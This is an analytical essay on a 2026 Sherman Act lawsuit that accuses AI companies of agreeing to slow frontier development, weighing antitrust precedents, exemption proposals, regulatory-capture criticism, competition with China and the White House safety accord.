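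The plaintiffs are suing under antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to Levine's summary of their evidence in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026), the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptances, and they quote his remark that coordination would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". They also allege that representatives of several companies had met regularly since July.

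Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the filing relies on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs emphasize three statements. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a waiver from antitrust law. On 14 September, Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

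Plaintiffs in cartel cases usually allege a price increase. These plaintiffs say instead that their subscriptions cost the same but will improve more slowly than they would have under competition, so they are overpaying. They admit that no product has been affected yet, because the alleged agreement was only days old and development takes months. That is a serious gap in their claim for damages, but it matters less for their request for an order forbidding the companies to continue.

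Damages could be large if the plaintiffs won, because a court would triple them. If, hypothetically, 50 million subscribers each lost $1 a month in value for a year, the loss would be $600 million and the award $1.8 billion, and the court could make any one of the companies pay all of it. AI companies could therefore have to pay damages for keeping to a voluntary moratorium, unlike the one in 1974, when biologists risked their colleagues' disapproval if they broke it.

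The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs also do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. In a longer version of the story, Huamani quotes their complaint that the companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

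When Levine last updated his account of the case, on 3 October, the companies had not responded and the court had not certified a class. Responses were due in mid-October, and the court had set the first case conference for 23 December. There is no sign of a ruling before that date.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, covers only joint action. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court described an agreement as a conscious commitment to a common scheme, which doesn't require a signed document. But in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the court threw out a claim that telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories, because each might have stayed out for its own reasons. If four AI companies slowed down separately because the same incident frightened them all, they would not violate Section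 1.

*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) seems to strengthen the plaintiffs' position. A cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose the same restrictions on rival cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court held that they had joined a common plan, even if they had never discussed it with one another, because each knew that the others had received the same invitation. Everyone who replied to Amodei also knew that others had received the same invitation.

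But the distributors changed the terms on which they supplied films, while the AI companies may only have praised an essay. A post that says "Dario is right" doesn't make clear what its writer has agreed to do. Musk's company may have the best defence, since Lehane did not name it among those working together. Amodei can also point out that he asked for government support before companies coordinated on pace. The joint work that Lehane confirmed could matter more than the posts, but its content is not public. The claim would be weak if the companies were comparing ways to test models, and much stronger if they were discussing when to train the next ones.

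The endorsements' vagueness makes them easier to defend in court but weak as restraint. A dependable moratorium would name the suspended work, give a date and let outsiders check compliance, and each of those terms would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. The evaluators could also create a legal problem, because a team that worked inside several companies and told each one that the others were keeping to a shared limit would be doing much the same job as the monitor of a cartel.

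### Safety as a justification

Some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, which means that judges condemn them whatever the defendants' reasons. Judges assess most others under the rule of reason, which has three stages. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also benefits competition, for example by making possible a product that none of them could have offered alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement.

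AI companies would want to argue that competition had become dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It claimed that engineers who competed on price would do careless work and endanger the public. Justice John Paul Stevens called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and an industry that disagreed had to persuade Congress. The court therefore would not consider whether bidding made buildings less safe.

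Amodei's case for coordination resembles the engineers', since he too thinks that commercial rivalry makes people cut corners. He fears a far greater disaster, but Stevens left no room for a defence that grows stronger with the danger. A judge who believed there was a real chance of catastrophe without coordination might look hard for a way around the precedent, but a company's lawyers would be rash to count on that.

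The companies would do better to argue that safety is part of what they sell. Stevens accepted that ethical rules can sometimes promote competition, and buyers may want AI more if they can trust it. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official quoted by ABC News, suggested judging AI as people judge airlines, by whether they arrive on time and do not crash. Shared tests and accident information fit this argument fairly well, but a limit on how fast anyone may improve a model does not. Under such a limit, subscribers would give up some capability mainly to protect people who may not be customers.

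The 1969 lawsuit against the largest American car makers also gives a reason to be suspicious of rivals who agree to improve their products slowly. The Justice Department sued the companies for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled that year without admitting to breaking the law. In that case, the companies were accused of delaying the technology that protected the public.

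In June, Anthropic's research institute raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. Before Amodei's essay appeared, Nicholas Felstead replied in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent it.

### Would university scientists have faced the same risk?

The biologists who observed the 1974 moratorium had also agreed with their rivals to hold back, but they were probably safe from a lawsuit of this kind because the Sherman Act concerns trade and commerce. They were not selling the suspended experiments, so a plaintiff would have struggled to identify a market or an overcharged customer. Many lawyers at the time also believed that the Act did not cover the learned professions. The Supreme Court rejected that belief in June 1975, four months after the Asilomar conference, in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar*, a case about lawyers' minimum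 fees.

Universities are not generally immune from antitrust law. In 1991 the Justice Department sued MIT and the eight Ivy League universities for agreeing on how much financial aid to offer students admitted to more than one of them. Only MIT refused to settle. In 1993 an appeals court ruled that setting what students pay is commerce, but told the trial judge to consider more fully the social benefits MIT claimed. Because MIT had a charitable purpose, its defense received more consideration than the engineers' had.

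So an agreement among academics not to run an experiment would still carry little antitrust risk today if none of them stood to make money from it. Few groups of leading scientists met that condition for long after 1974. If the same biologists had written their letter in 1980, a competitor that wanted to do the suspended work could have accused some of them of protecting their own firms.

The position of researchers employed by AI companies is less like that of academics. The plaintiffs in *Buist* cite the July statement, which senior employees of several companies signed, as evidence that coordination was already beginning. The signatories asked the government to act, and such requests usually have legal protection, so the statement may carry little weight in court. But the complaint gives company lawyers a reason to advise staff against signing similar statements. The same caution could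 stop the kind of negotiations between companies that Balesni was conducting before OpenAI dismissed him.

### The argument over an exemption

Amodei had asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." The best argument for a waiver is that fear of antitrust law can prevent cooperation that would harm nobody. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources as ways to reduce catastrophic risks, and warns that companies may avoid them even where the benefit is clear. A company that is unsure whether a meeting is legal can cancel it, but then no one points out a competitor's careless mistake.

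An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, describes possible remedies. Congress could protect safety work as it protected companies that share information about cyber threats. Without a new law, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could state in guidance that they would judge honest safety research under the rule of reason. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidance on collaboration between competitors.

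Guidance would be quicker, but it would only inform the companies of what the agencies intend to do. It would not stop customers from suing, as the subscribers did in *Buist*. A waiver from the president or the Justice Department would probably have the same weakness. Only Congress can reliably protect companies from private claims. Congress has protected small groups this way before. After the MIT case, it temporarily allowed universities to agree on some principles of financial aid, and it let that exemption expire in 2022.

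Opponents of an antitrust exemption don't trust the companies asking for it. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and discuss how to organise safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. The opponents' suspicion is reasonable, because companies that meet to discuss dangerous models will learn about one another's plans and could agree on a delay that happens to suit their budgets. An official who had to approve each delay would need to know nearly as much about AI as the companies do.

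Altman disagreed with Amodei. According to Huamani, he thought OpenAI could start building confidence in AI safety without first getting an exemption or a new law. He was right about much of the work, because a company can admit evaluators, publish its test results or hold back a model without anyone's permission. His remark is much less convincing if it extends to limits on pace, the part of Amodei's plan that would have slowed anyone down. The plaintiffs read it that way, but Altman had not clearly said so.

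An antitrust exemption for sharing safety information and testing jointly seems worth the risk if it expires and requires the companies to keep records. The case for letting them set the pace of development themselves is much weaker, because they would be deciding how much competition to face, and the public would have to take their word that the reason was safety.

### The charge of regulatory capture

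Late on 12 September, David Sacks, a technology investor who had worked for Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or a trick before the midterm elections. Regulatory capture means that an industry gets rules written to suit itself, often at the expense of newcomers.

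The companies had political reasons to speak up when they did. The elections were 51 days away, data centres were unpopular, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Wanting to avoid legislation does not make restraint insincere, since Brenner had given the biologists at Asilomar much the same warning and they went on to follow rules that slowed their work.

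Dave Karpf, who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, made a more careful criticism. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. The leading company has the least to lose from a rule that holds everyone at the same speed. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not enough to delay the share sale.

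The companies can answer part of this. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit evaluators without demanding anything in return. OpenAI also stopped some of its own training twice in 2026 while its competitors continued, which is close to what Sacks had asked for, though security failures forced it to. Pacing would probably hurt new companies less than most regulation would, because a limit on the frontier would not affect a firm that had not yet reached it.

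The rest of the charge is harder to answer. Either company could have met Sacks's challenge by announcing a slower schedule for its next model and keeping to it after its rivals went ahead. Even the subscribers suing them agree that this would be legal. But it would be expensive, and neither company had done it by early December.

### Chinese developers

Other critics objected that a slowdown in America would help China. Berkowitz saw no similar movement among Chinese developers. Amodei had raised the problem himself, writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

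His limit has an awkward consequence for his plan. Let D be the time American companies would take, at full speed, to build models with some dangerous level of capability. If they slow to a fraction r of full speed, they take D/r instead. Chinese developers who are L months behind and do not slow down get there after D + L. The American companies arrive first only if

D/r − D ≤ L

The left-hand side is the extra time gained by pacing, so it can't be longer than the lead. If D is 18 months and the lead is six months, the American companies could slow to three-quarters of full speed, which would give them exactly six more months. Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" to work on alignment, which coordination among democracies cannot provide if the lead is shorter than that.

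The calculation assumes that the two countries make progress independently, but Chinese developers who learn from American models would slow down too if those models improved more slowly. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on advanced chips, which might lengthen the lead. Arriving second is a serious loss if the worry is that China will have better weapons, but if nobody yet knows how to control the system, the country that builds it first may also be the first to have an accident with it.

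A treaty would ease the constraint. Amodei thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He thought a joint system for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be hardest. He argued that each side would lose little by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast, and compared the limit to treaties that capped the number of missiles.

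The comparison is weak on verification. Each side can count the other's missile silos and submarines, but two data centres that look identical from outside may be doing quite different work. Both China and the United States would have to let in something like embedded evaluators. The governments had achieved something more modest by November. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it. A hotline does not slow anyone down, but each government would need some such channel before it could trust the other about anything harder.

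### The White House accord

President Trump at first rejected the calls for regulation. He wrote on social media that efforts to limit AI were part of a "conspiracy", and that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies. On 19 September he said he would form an AI task force and appoint an "AI czar".

Ten days later, on 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei later wrote that the accord also advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators.

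The accord therefore adopted the part of Amodei's plan that companies could carry out separately and left out the slowdown. That probably made it safe under antitrust law, since a company that improves its own audits does not restrict what it sells. But the accord gave companies no protection if they wanted to go further, because a voluntary accord cannot suspend the Sherman Act, even with the president's signature.

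It did help to spread the use of embedded evaluators, which only one company had promised three weeks earlier. By November Anthropic had begun working with them, and OpenAI had started its pilot. Amodei had compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, while no such power backs an evaluator who finds a problem at Anthropic. He is right about penalties, but an evaluator who can report incidents to people outside the company still makes a secret breach riskier. The 1977 breach at UCSF became public only when a reporter exposed it.

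### Amodei's proposals for legislation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei turned to legislation. He proposed that a law on frontier AI should have at least five elements:

- companies would have to assess the risks of their models;
- models would undergo testing and companies would undergo audits;
- companies would have to admit embedded evaluators;
- speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement;
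- the law would govern the pace of frontier development more generally.

A law would avoid most of the trouble that the September endorsements caused. Companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with one another, so subscribers would have little to sue over. The law would also back evaluators with the penalties that Karpf found missing. Companies may campaign for such a law together. The Supreme Court decided in 1961, in a case about railroads that had lobbied against truckers, that competitors who jointly seek legislation do not violate the Sherman Act, even when they hope it will hurt their rivals.

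Congress would first have to pass the law. Several leading Democrats wanted sweeping action on AI, but Republicans had largely followed Trump, who had just signed an accord under which the companies supervised themselves. The proposals would also face the charge of regulatory capture in Congress, since the author's company would be subject to the law and had a strong interest in its details.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had meanwhile taken first steps towards following the five principles voluntarily, and hoped to formalise them over time. Anthropic can do this legally because it is acting alone, but this also means that nobody outside the company can hold it to those steps if a competitor that has not taken them moves ahead. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its earlier pledge to pause because it feared that a competitor without such restraints would move ahead.
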